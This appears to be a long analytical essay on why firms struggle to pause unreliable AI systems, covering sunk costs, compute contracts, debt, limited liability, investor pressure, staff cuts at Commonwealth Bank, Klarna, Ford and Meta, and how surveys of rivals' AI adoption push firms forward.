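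Executives defended the spending by arguing that they would miss the opportunity if they waited. Amazon conceded on its earnings call that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". Meta said its Muse AI was very expensive to run for now, but predicted that its cost efficiency would improve more than tenfold within a year. If that forecast is right, running Muse at a loss is a sensible way to keep a place in the market. But optimism about past spending can inflate such forecasts, as it did in the aircraft experiments.

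### Debt and the next payment

A loan repayment is also a committed cost, but it need not affect the decision. If the insurer had borrowed the original $30m and owed the bank $3m a quarter, it would owe that money whether it continued, paused or stopped. Every option would be worse by the same amount, so their ranking would not change. The take-or-pay contract mattered because it removed a saving the insurer would otherwise have made by switching off.

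Debt makes a pause more costly when the firm needs the system's revenue to meet the next payment. Imagine a developer that earns $20m a quarter from its only product, owes its lenders $15m a quarter and has $10m in the bank. Its revenue covers the payment, but if it pauses for a quarter, it falls $5m short. Lenders can often demand the whole loan back after a missed payment, so the owners could lose the company as well as the $20m in revenue. With $15m in the bank, the developer could make the payment and would lose only the revenue.

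The firm could try to borrow enough to get through the pause, but it would be asking for the loan just after announcing doubts about the product whose revenue has to repay it. A manager who foresees this difficulty has a reason to avoid starting an investigation, or to keep one quiet.

Lenders have begun to finance AI chips directly. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were seeking buyers for about $36bn of debt, according to Augment's investor guide, *Anthropic's S-1*. A new company would use the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. The lenders would depend on Anthropic's rent for repayment, so a long interruption in Anthropic's income would put them at risk too.

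For now, Anthropic could survive a short pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the October prospectus that the company had $131bn on hand, nearly twice what its computing and lease commitments require over the following year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0bn, so it could still have paid its bills even if it had switched off every product for three months.

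OpenAI's finances are harder to interpret. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no debt and had spent only $46m of its own capital in a quarter. Yet it spent $34bn in 2025 against revenue of $13bn, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A company in that position has no lenders to satisfy, but it needs investors to keep supplying money.

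Later payments are a bigger problem for Anthropic than next year's. The $451.6bn due by the end of 2030 averages about $106bn a year, while annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68bn. Cash reserves can cover part of the difference, but Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A pause of a few weeks would hardly affect that plan, but one long enough for customers to switch to a competitor and stay there could seriously disrupt it.

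### Losses beyond what the owners can lose

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. A firm is *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, counts being judgment-proof among the distortions that can lead firms to take too little care, because it caps their losses.

Take a company with assets of $100m and no debt, whose managers suspect a dangerous fault in a system they sell. If they keep selling it while they investigate, there is a 98% chance that the company earns an extra $5m and a 2% chance that the fault causes $1bn of harm. For everyone taken together, the average result of continuing is

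0.98 × $5m − 0.02 × $1,000m = −$15.1m.

The owners can lose only the company's $100m, so the average result for them is

0.98 × $5m − 0.02 × $100m = +$2.9m.

The owners do better by continuing, and in the bad case the victims go without $900m of compensation. If the company's assets were $2bn, the owners would bear the whole loss and want to pause.

Borrowing makes the problem worse. If lenders supplied $80m of the $100m, the owners have only $20m at stake, and continuing is worth $4.5m to them. Lenders who see the danger may charge more interest or insist on safeguards, but they too can lose only what they lent. Trout adds that firms may expect the government to rescue them, which would also limit their losses.

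The owners of a very valuable developer have more to lose than those of a start-up, so limited liability should make them less careless. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so limited liability should distort its choices only where the possible harm is enormous. But most of that valuation rests on forecasts of future profits, and a disaster could wipe it out before any victim collected damages. Suppliers with large unpaid contracts would also compete with victims for whatever was left.

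Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurance can make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It helps only if the insurer more than offsets that effect, for instance by monitoring the firm or refusing cover until it fixes a fault.

### Growth promised to investors

A share is a claim on future profits, so its price depends heavily on expected growth. In the simplest formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and profit's growth rate. If investors require a 10% return and expect profit to grow 7% a year forever, the company is worth about 33 times next year's profit.

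Suppose this company pauses its only product and loses a quarter of a year's profit. If investors still expect 7% growth afterwards, its value falls by less than 1%. If the pause convinces them that growth will be 6%, the company is worth only 25 times its profit, and its value falls by a further 25%. The main cost of the pause then comes from what investors conclude about the product. But they might conclude that the company avoids expensive accidents, and its value could rise.

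Anthropic sold its shares on expectations of very fast growth. The price was $83 a share, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth was already slowing. Revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third.

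Anthropic's listing came during a sell-off in AI shares. On 6 November, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) described doubts among potential investors that the company could list that month. On 17 November, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) reported fears of an AI bubble and rising financing costs.

Anthropic still listed two days later, raising a record $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The following morning, its shares fell more than 6% before the market opened (Randall, *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*, 2026). For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 6% fall is $90bn, more than five times its third-quarter revenue. Although no pause caused the fall, it shows how much more a change in investors' mood can cost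 the owners than a few weeks of lost sales.

A lower share price hurts staff and founders who own shares and reduces what the company gets for any new shares it sells, though it does not take cash out of the company. Pressure from investors should therefore be strongest shortly before a company raises money. OpenAI is still in that position. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852bn (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), then put off the listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training twice between August and October, so a planned listing does not rule out a pause.

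Outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they can't vote the founders out. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. If so, the wish to attract investors affected how the company described itself, though not necessarily what it would do about an unreliable model.

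Companies can reduce the shock of a pause by warning investors early. Anthropic disclosed in its November filing that its models might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules. Shareholders who bought after that warning have less reason to treat a safety delay as news about the company's prospects.

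### When capital does not prevent a pause

The filings show what these companies owe, but not that any of them refused to pause because of it. That link is an inference from the contract terms and the arithmetic above, and other facts about the industry weaken it.

A data centre can run many models, so pausing one product need not leave the equipment idle. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4bn on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for research. If it withdrew a faulty model from sale, its researchers could probably use the chips that had been running it, though the company would still lose the revenue.

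A pause in training would free much more capacity, and Anthropic could use some of it to serve customers. It was also renting expensive extra computing at short notice and could let some of those contracts lapse first. While computing is scarce, a developer might recover much of the cost of a training pause. Moving work between chips would take effort, though, because Anthropic uses three different chip designs.

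If the insurer's supplier can sell the idle capacity to someone else for $2m a quarter and passes that money on to the insurer, pausing loses $1m instead of $5m. Continuing still loses $6m, so the advantage of pausing goes back up from $1m to $5m. A firm that negotiates a right to resell unused capacity, or to switch it to another model, keeps most of its freedom to pause.

A developer that pauses can resell its computing capacity only while somebody else wants it. If every leading developer stopped training at once, they would all have spare chips, and the resale price would fall. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. An industry-wide agreement would protect Anthropic from losing customers to rivals, but would make it harder to offset its computing commitments by reselling capacity.

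Scarce capital can also force firms to stop. The four large technology companies had $62bn of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier according to Fitzgerald. If lenders and shareholders become less willing to fund them, companies will have to drop some projects, including ones that executives would prefer to keep. Guenzel's merger study is consistent with this, since sunk costs had less effect on firms that struggled to raise money.

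However, a shortage of money mostly ends projects that lose money, and an unreliable system may be profitable. The insurer that bore half the cost of its errors expected to earn $1m a quarter by keeping its system running. If it were short of cash, it would have more reason to continue, because the profit would help pay its bills while claimants bore the rest of the damage.

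## How staff cuts make it harder to go back

So far, the insurer could switch off its AI system and hand the claims back to its staff at once. But many firms adopt AI to employ fewer people, and a firm that has let those people go has to rebuild that staff before it can pause the AI. Rebuilding usually gets more expensive the longer the staff have been gone, even if the AI makes as many errors as before.

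### What a rollback costs

The first expense is rehiring. The firm has to find people and may have to pay more than it used to, since its former staff have other jobs and remember why they were let go. Ordinary wages are not an extra cost of going back, because the $7m a quarter that the insurer saves by using the system already includes them.

Retraining costs more the longer the AI has done the work. An employee who returns after a month needs little help. After two years, the policies and forms have changed, and the few employees who stayed to supervise the AI may be out of practice at deciding claims. If the most experienced people have left, new hires also have nobody to learn from.

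The insurer may also have to pay for both the AI and new staff for a while, because the new staff can't take every claim on their first day. If it has shut down its old claims software, it must also restore that and copy over every claim the AI has handled since.

Suppose that whenever the insurer first switches the AI off, it has to spend $3m on rehiring, $2m on retraining and $3m on running both systems, a total of $8m. The rest of the original example is unchanged, so the insurer still pays the fee only when it uses the system. Continuing still loses an expected $6m. Stopping now costs $8m, and the value of pausing falls from +$1m to −$7m.

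If the insurer can investigate without switching the system off, it can also run the system for a quarter at an expected loss of $2m, spend $1m to find out the error rate, and rebuild the fallback only if errors turn out to be expensive. This option has an expected value of −2 − 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × (−8) = −$5m.

| Choice | Fallback intact | Fallback costs $8m to rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | −$6m | −$6m |
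| Investigate with the system on | −$1m | −$5m |
| Pause for one quarter | +$1m | −$7m |
| Stop | $0 | −$8m |

The insurer does best to pause a suspect system only if it still has its staff. Once they are gone, it does best to leave the system running while it investigates, and even carrying on and learning nothing is better than pausing. If it discovered with only one quarter left that errors were expensive, it would leave the system on, because switching off would cost $8m and the errors would cost $6m.

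Losing the staff who could take over from the AI makes short pauses especially difficult. Under the take-or-pay contract, a one-quarter pause cost less than stopping for good, but the insurer needs the same people for either because claims keep arriving. It could let claims pile up for a few days, but a bank could hardly leave its phone line unanswered for that long.

The severance pay is sunk, but the $8m is a future cost that the insurer avoids by continuing, so counting it is not the sunk cost mistake. If the insurer made a mistake, it was cutting staff before it knew the error rate. An intact fallback would have been worth $6m to it, the difference between +$1m and −$5m.

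### Commonwealth Bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a set of job cuts before the affected staff had left. In June 2025 it began using a voice bot on its customer enquiries line to work out what callers want and pass them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

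In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members say that calls were going up and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank would not share its call figures, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank backed down in August, shortly before a hearing set for the 25th. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the 45 roles had never been redundant and that "we should have been more thorough". The union said managers had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

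Both sides could have been right about the calls. If, for example, the bot removed 2,000 calls a week but other causes added 5,000, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer, and the bank would have needed more people even though the bot was useful. The bank kept its figures private, so outsiders can't check this. They also can't tell how much the bank changed its mind because of call volumes and how much because of the approaching hearing.

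The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment. The planned cut was less than 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff. Because the 45 were still employed, the bank avoided almost all the costs of a rollback. It reversed only the job cuts, and neither side announced an end to the voice bot.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm to have gone back to human customer service. It stopped hiring in 2023, except for engineers. On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The company claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did and would add $40m to its 2024 profit.

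The 700 is an estimate of workload, and Klarna did not say it had dismissed 700 people. Its headcount had fallen by about a quarter by the end of 2023, but a spokesperson told Hogg (*Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, 2024) that AI did not directly explain the fall. In 2024 Klarna said it had reduced its staff from 5,000 to 3,800 (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, The Star, 2025), but that drop includes part of the 2023 fall.

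In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He gave no figures to support this judgement. Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

It need not contradict the earlier claim about satisfaction. Siemiatkowski later said that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, better than people do, but that customers with complex problems are happier with a skilled agent (March (2025), *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). A tech writer who tried the assistant in 2024 found that it recited documentation and quickly passed users on to a human. If human agents received the harder cases, equal average satisfaction scores would not show that the assistant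 could have handled those cases equally well.

Klarna restored very little at first. Ivanova counted two new freelance agents, hired in a pilot that let them choose their own hours. Klarna hoped such freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it still paid other companies to provide, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. It had therefore always had human agents to fall back on. Klarna also moved engineers and marketers into customer support, according to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*, a summary of a Business Insider story.

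Meanwhile, the assistant took on more work. According to CX Dive, Klarna said the assistant did the work of 800 agents in May 2025 and 853 in November, when it also claimed savings of $60m. Siemiatkowski complained that the headlines about a failed experiment were wrong, but in September 2025 he also told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on AI and had spent six months correcting course. Klarna added people for hard cases without pausing the system, so its case is weak evidence that a firm can go back after replacing its staff.

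### Ford and Meta

Ford (2026) said that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers over the past few years to review designs every week. It did not say that AI had replaced anyone, although several news outlets reported in June 2026 that Ford was rehiring experienced engineers because AI had fallen short.

Ford's executives connected the hiring to AI when they spoke to reporters. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce good quality. The chief operating officer also said in TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* that Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires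 experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*.

Ford's story is therefore an example of lost expertise, but not of a company reversing AI layoffs. Ford needed about three years to hire the engineers, some of them from its suppliers. During that time, recalls were costing it $4.8bn a year by mid-2024, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new-car quality, but it had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing and overhauled its software testing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the veterans. Ford also kept its AI and had the engineers reprogram the tools that weren't working.

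In January 2026, Meta executives began planning for AI to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%. They planned layoffs for May and another round for November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg called off the planning for November, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Meta confirmed the main facts to Reuters. On 20 May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, and it moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*).

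Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Employees were in revolt, and Meta's data on AI agents were disappointing. Code changes to its internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, but new or improved features that reached users had risen only 36%, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026). Technical and security incidents had risen 40%, and the time staff spent on them had risen 70%. Those incidents might have come from faults in AI-written code, the amount of new code, or the loss of people who knew the systems.

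Gergely (2026) describes that loss in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Some Meta teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with their workloads. Others lost key engineers, and knowledge that nobody else on the team had, when Meta reassigned those engineers to label training data. Gergely also points out that a healthy rota for responding to emergencies needs at least six people. In a team of three to five, at most two remain if one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment. A team that small might keep an AI-run service going on a normal day but be unable to take over when the AI fails.

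Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reported that Meta later let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams. Meta could do this because they still worked there. Cancelling the November cuts was easier still, since it required no hiring or training. The 8,000 people Meta had laid off were much harder to get back, and it did not announce any plan to rehire them.

### Who can go back, and who makes the news

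All four companies still had people to turn to or could hire them. The Commonwealth Bank and Meta cancelled cuts they had not yet completed, Klarna had kept thousands of outsourced agents, and Ford found engineers among its former employees and suppliers. Ford had lost the most expertise of the four and took years to rebuild it. None of the companies shut down its AI altogether, so none had to replace everything the AI did.

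The bank and Klarna also had people who could expose the problem. The bank's staff could see the calls coming in, and their union could take the dispute to a tribunal. Klarna's chief executive was willing to admit a mistake in public, but only after he had boasted so much that hiring two freelancers made international news.

These cases are weak evidence of how often firms manage to go back. If 100 firms cut staff and then found their AI unreliable, 20 might still have a fallback and return to it, while the other 80 kept the system because rebuilding would cost too much. Reporters could write about the 20 reversals, but the other 80 firms would have nothing to announce, and from outside they would look much like firms whose AI works well. Anyone who judged from the news would conclude that going back is easy.

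News coverage may also miss successful reversals, because a firm that never boasted about replacing its staff can rehire them without anyone noticing. Finding the firms that are stuck would take other evidence, such as rising complaints, longer waits or repeated calls about the same problem after staff cuts. A researcher would also need to know whether the firm had tried to rehire, since some firms keep a bad service because it is cheap.

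The Commonwealth Bank's later cuts show how the staff a firm could fall back on can shrink with less resistance. In 2026 the bank cut hundreds of contractor jobs at a call centre in South Africa as AI took over customer chats, according to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands*. By May its messaging system was handling nearly nine in ten conversations without human help. The bank had also hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres that year, and there is no sign that the system is failing. But Australian rules on consultation and redundancy generally do not cover contractors, so those workers had less power to challenge the bank's figures than the 45 employees had in 2025. If the system started to fail, the bank would have to find and train people to do work those contractors already knew.

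## How figures on competitors' adoption push firms forward

An insurer that has kept its staff, pays only for what it uses and ignores its $30m sunk cost may still hesitate to pause because its competitors use AI. Managers mostly encounter this pressure through adoption figures, which vary widely. In autumn 2026, one survey found that 88% of small British businesses regularly use AI, while a government survey put the share of all British businesses at 32%. Economists have begun to test how such figures affect firms' plans, looking for *strategic complementarity*, in which one firm's investment raises the amount other firms want to invest.

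### Why a rival's adoption matters

Rivals' adoption can influence a firm through two channels, which Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, call competition and learning.

Competition makes a firm fear falling behind. In the opening example, the insurer lost nothing by going back to its old way of working, and the pause was worth $1m. Suppose that most of its rivals now settle claims faster with AI, so it loses customers worth $4m in every quarter that its own system is off. The pause lasts one quarter, but there is a one-in-two chance that errors turn out to be expensive and the system stays off for two more, which would cost another $8m. The pause is therefore worth 1 − 4 − ½ × 8 = −$7m. Continuing still loses an expected $6m over three quarters, so the insurer does better to continue, even though the system is as unreliable as before. Continuing becomes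 the better choice once the loss of customers exceeds $3.5m a quarter.

Learning means the firm treats its rivals' adoption as evidence that the technology works. The insurer thought cheap and expensive errors were equally likely. If pausing would lose it no customers, continuing is the better choice only when it puts the chance of cheap errors above 85%. To justify that change, widespread adoption would have to be nearly six times as likely if such systems make cheap errors as if they make expensive ones. That is a lot to infer from an adoption figure, because rivals may know no more about their own error rates than the insurer does.

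The two channels should affect a pause differently. A firm that has just had bad news about its own system has better evidence than its rivals' behaviour, so it has less to learn from its rivals, but it can still lose customers to them.

Baumann and colleagues combine both channels in a model. Leaving out foreign firms, a firm's best choice is

investment = (1 − λ) × believed return + λ × expected investment by rivals,

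where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much firms' returns depend on one another. Suppose λ is ½, and every firm believes that AI's return justifies 4% of its budget but expects its rivals to spend 10%. Each firm then spends ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7%. When the firms see that the others spent only 7%, they cut their own spending to 5.5%, and it keeps falling towards 4%. False beliefs about rivals can thus make a whole industry spend more than any firm in it thinks AI is worth, until accurate figures arrive.

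### Following the crowd

That correction may not happen if each firm takes the 7% as a sign that the others know something. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how sensible people can mislead one another in this way. In his example, general opinion slightly favours restaurant A over restaurant B next door. Of 100 people with private tips, 99 have heard that B is better, but the one who has heard that A is better chooses first and goes there. The next person sees this, reckons that the two tips cancel out, and follows general opinion to A. Everyone after that does the same, so the crowd at A reflects only one person's tip.

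Adoption could likewise be high even when few firms have seen AI succeed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Most of these executives expected gains later, so a firm that copies their adoption of AI is relying largely on their expectations.

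Managers may also follow others to protect their reputations, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990. Observers can attribute a mistake to bad luck if everyone made it, but they blame a manager who was wrong alone. Suppose competitors are deploying a system that a manager thinks has a 60% chance of being faulty. Being wrong alone would do 5 points of damage to the manager's career, and being wrong along with everyone else would do 1 point. The expected damage is 2 points from pausing (40% × 5) and 0.6 points from deploying (60% × 1), so a manager protecting their career would deploy a system they think is probably faulty.

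If most rivals use AI, the manager expects 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points of damage from continuing and 0.4 × 5 = 2 from pausing. If few rivals use it, the expected damage is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points from continuing and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from pausing. With the same evidence, the manager continues in the first case and pauses in the second. Better information about the faults may not help, because the manager already thinks the system is probably faulty.

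In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations tend to copy others they regard as successful when they do not understand a technology well or are unsure of their own goals. Copying makes them look competent and modern, whether or not it improves their work. On this account, a board might keep an AI system because well-run insurers are expected to have one, even if nobody has compared the gains with the errors.

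### Three experiments

If firms in an industry adopt AI at the same time, they may be copying one another, or they may all be responding to the same fall in its price. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their rivals use AI.

Baumann and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2025 through the European Central Bank's regular survey of firms' access to finance. They asked senior executives to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then told half of the firms the actual shares, calculated from an earlier round of the survey. The analysis covers 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries.

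On average, the executives guessed that about 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, which was 14 percentage points too low. The firms that learned the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the others. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Firms responded almost entirely to news about domestic firms. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic rivals it expected to invest in AI, a firm raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 points. Beliefs about German, French and Italian firms had no statistically significant effect, even though executives in every country thought those firms were ahead of their own country's. This is some evidence against firms copying whoever looks most advanced, though an executive might still copy an individual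 company they admire.

Most of the change was in how much firms planned to spend. Among firms that received no information, 78% already planned to invest in AI. The estimated effect on whether a firm would invest at all was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025, *The Innovation Race*) ran a similar experiment earlier that year with about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. They told half of the firms what share of similar companies used AI or robots, or planned to by the end of 2024. The share of firms that intended to use robots by 2027 rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Intentions to use AI hardly changed, with estimates of +2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and −0.2 points for generative AI.

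Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024) is the plan for an experiment that divided about 6,000 German firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would read about studies in which AI raised productivity, another would learn the adoption rate in its own industry, and the third would receive no information. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) found that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Among firms whose respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those given information were also more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

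Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it too. They may have realised that AI gave them less of an advantage than they had thought. Such price cuts would increase pressure on other firms, because customers would have more reason to leave an insurer that paused its AI and returned to slower, costlier work. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more hopeful about their business. This looks more like learning than competition, because firms that mainly feared falling behind should have become gloomier.

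### Why the results differ

The Italian and European results on AI conflict less than they appear to. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm would use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much of its investment would go to AI. An Italian firm that already planned to use AI could have decided to double its spending on it without changing its answer. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms would invest, they too found no clear effect.

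The information also differed, because the Italian firms saw a combined figure for AI and robots, which a metalworking company might have read as news about robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI was too new to create the same urgency, since most firms that used it were still experimenting. About half of the firms already intended to use it, which left less room for an increase. Firm size may also matter. The Italian survey covered firms with at least 20 employees, while more than half of those in the European study had fewer than 15, and the estimated effect there was larger among smaller firms.

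The Italian estimates are also imprecise. They are consistent with an increase of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI or 5.1 points for generative AI, and the effect for robots was only 6.7 points. The study therefore provides little evidence that figures on rivals leave firms' AI plans unchanged.

Neither study establishes whether competition or learning explains more of the effect. If firms respond because they fear their rivals, the effect should be stronger where competition is stronger. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern, with an estimate of 0.80 in markets where many firms share the sales and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, but they warn that some of these estimates are weak. In Italy, the effect on robots was somewhat larger in concentrated markets, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

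Executives who have just heard that rivals are investing may also feel obliged to tell the researcher they have bigger plans. But a general wish to please would probably have affected all their answers. The Italian executives reported bigger plans for robots but not for AI, and the European ones responded to news about domestic firms but not foreign ones.

### How many firms use AI

Outside an experiment, executives have no single agreed figure for AI adoption. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that adoption had doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026)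 gives a second official figure, from the Office for National Statistics, and the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) gives a third.

Two surveys with commercial sponsors found higher AI adoption. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports on a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and Atos, an IT services company. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports on one by Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses.

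| British survey, 2026 | Businesses covered | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government adoption research | Representative sample | 32% |
| Office for National Statistics | Ten or more employees | 35% |
| UK Business Data Survey | Those that handle digitised data | 41% |
| British Chambers of Commerce and Atos | Mostly small and mid-sized | 54% |
| Intuit | Small, "regular" use only | 88% |

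The official figures are closer than they look. About 86% of businesses handle digitised data. If 41% of those use AI and businesses without digitised data use none, about 35% of all businesses use it. Intuit's higher figure is harder to explain. Intuit counted "regular" use among small firms, which should have made its figure lower than the government's, because small firms generally use AI less than large ones and regular use is a stricter test than any use. Perhaps Intuit reached people who already run their businesses on software.

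#### Wording

In the United States, a change in the wording of a survey question raised the measured rate of AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's biweekly survey asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from businesses counting their use of AI in marketing, administration and finance, rather than from a sudden rise in adoption.

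A chart of AI adoption could look alarming if it ignored the change in the survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the rate among companies with at least 250 employees was about 12% in September 2025 and 30% the following February, after the question had changed. Adoption among these companies did keep rising under the new wording, to 40.7% in October. Misleading charts can also reduce the pressure to adopt AI. In September 2025, just before the new question raised the figures, the investment firm Apollo published a chart suggesting that AI use by large companies was falling.

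The Census Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", though it explains that the term used to be AI. Willison says the new term might affect the answers.

Surveys also differ in how much AI use counts as adoption. The ECB found that about 70% of euro-area firms report some use of AI, but only 7% call their use significant. An executive who reads the 70% figure could easily assume that most rivals depend on AI, when many have barely tried it.

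#### Who gets counted

Suppose an industry has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910, and only the large one uses AI. A survey can correctly report either that 10% of firms use AI or that 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it.

National estimates of AI adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economist Allen, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers were employed by firms that used AI. The 18% figure counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. American companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Allen expects differences in sampling and weighting to explain most of the gap between the surveys.

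McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau's rate for all American businesses was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. More than a third of the respondents that McKinsey classified by size worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1bn. McKinsey's figure may be a fair guide for a multinational bank, but a local insurance broker can learn very little from it about similar firms.

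#### Who pays for the survey

Intuit, Atos and McKinsey all sell products or advice to firms that adopt AI, so they benefit when other firms feel behind. They can get a high figure without inventing anything, by asking a broad question, recruiting keen respondents or publicising their most striking result. Governments can also have an interest, but the British survey, which helps to track a government plan to spread AI through the economy, produced the lowest figure in the table.

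Respondents may also exaggerate. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which could raise the results of executive surveys. To measure the sponsor's influence properly, a vendor and a statistics office would have to ask random halves of the same sample the same question. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of Intuit's 88% comes from its commercial interest and how much from its choice of respondents.

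### Do firms overestimate their rivals?

In the experiments, most executives underestimated how much their rivals use AI. In Italy, 93% of the firms that received no information guessed at least 2.5 points too low, and only 5% guessed at least that much too high. Most firms in the European study also guessed too low, and accurate figures made firms plan to spend more. Inflated vendor surveys therefore don't fully explain the pressure from rivals' adoption, since such surveys would lead executives to guess too high.

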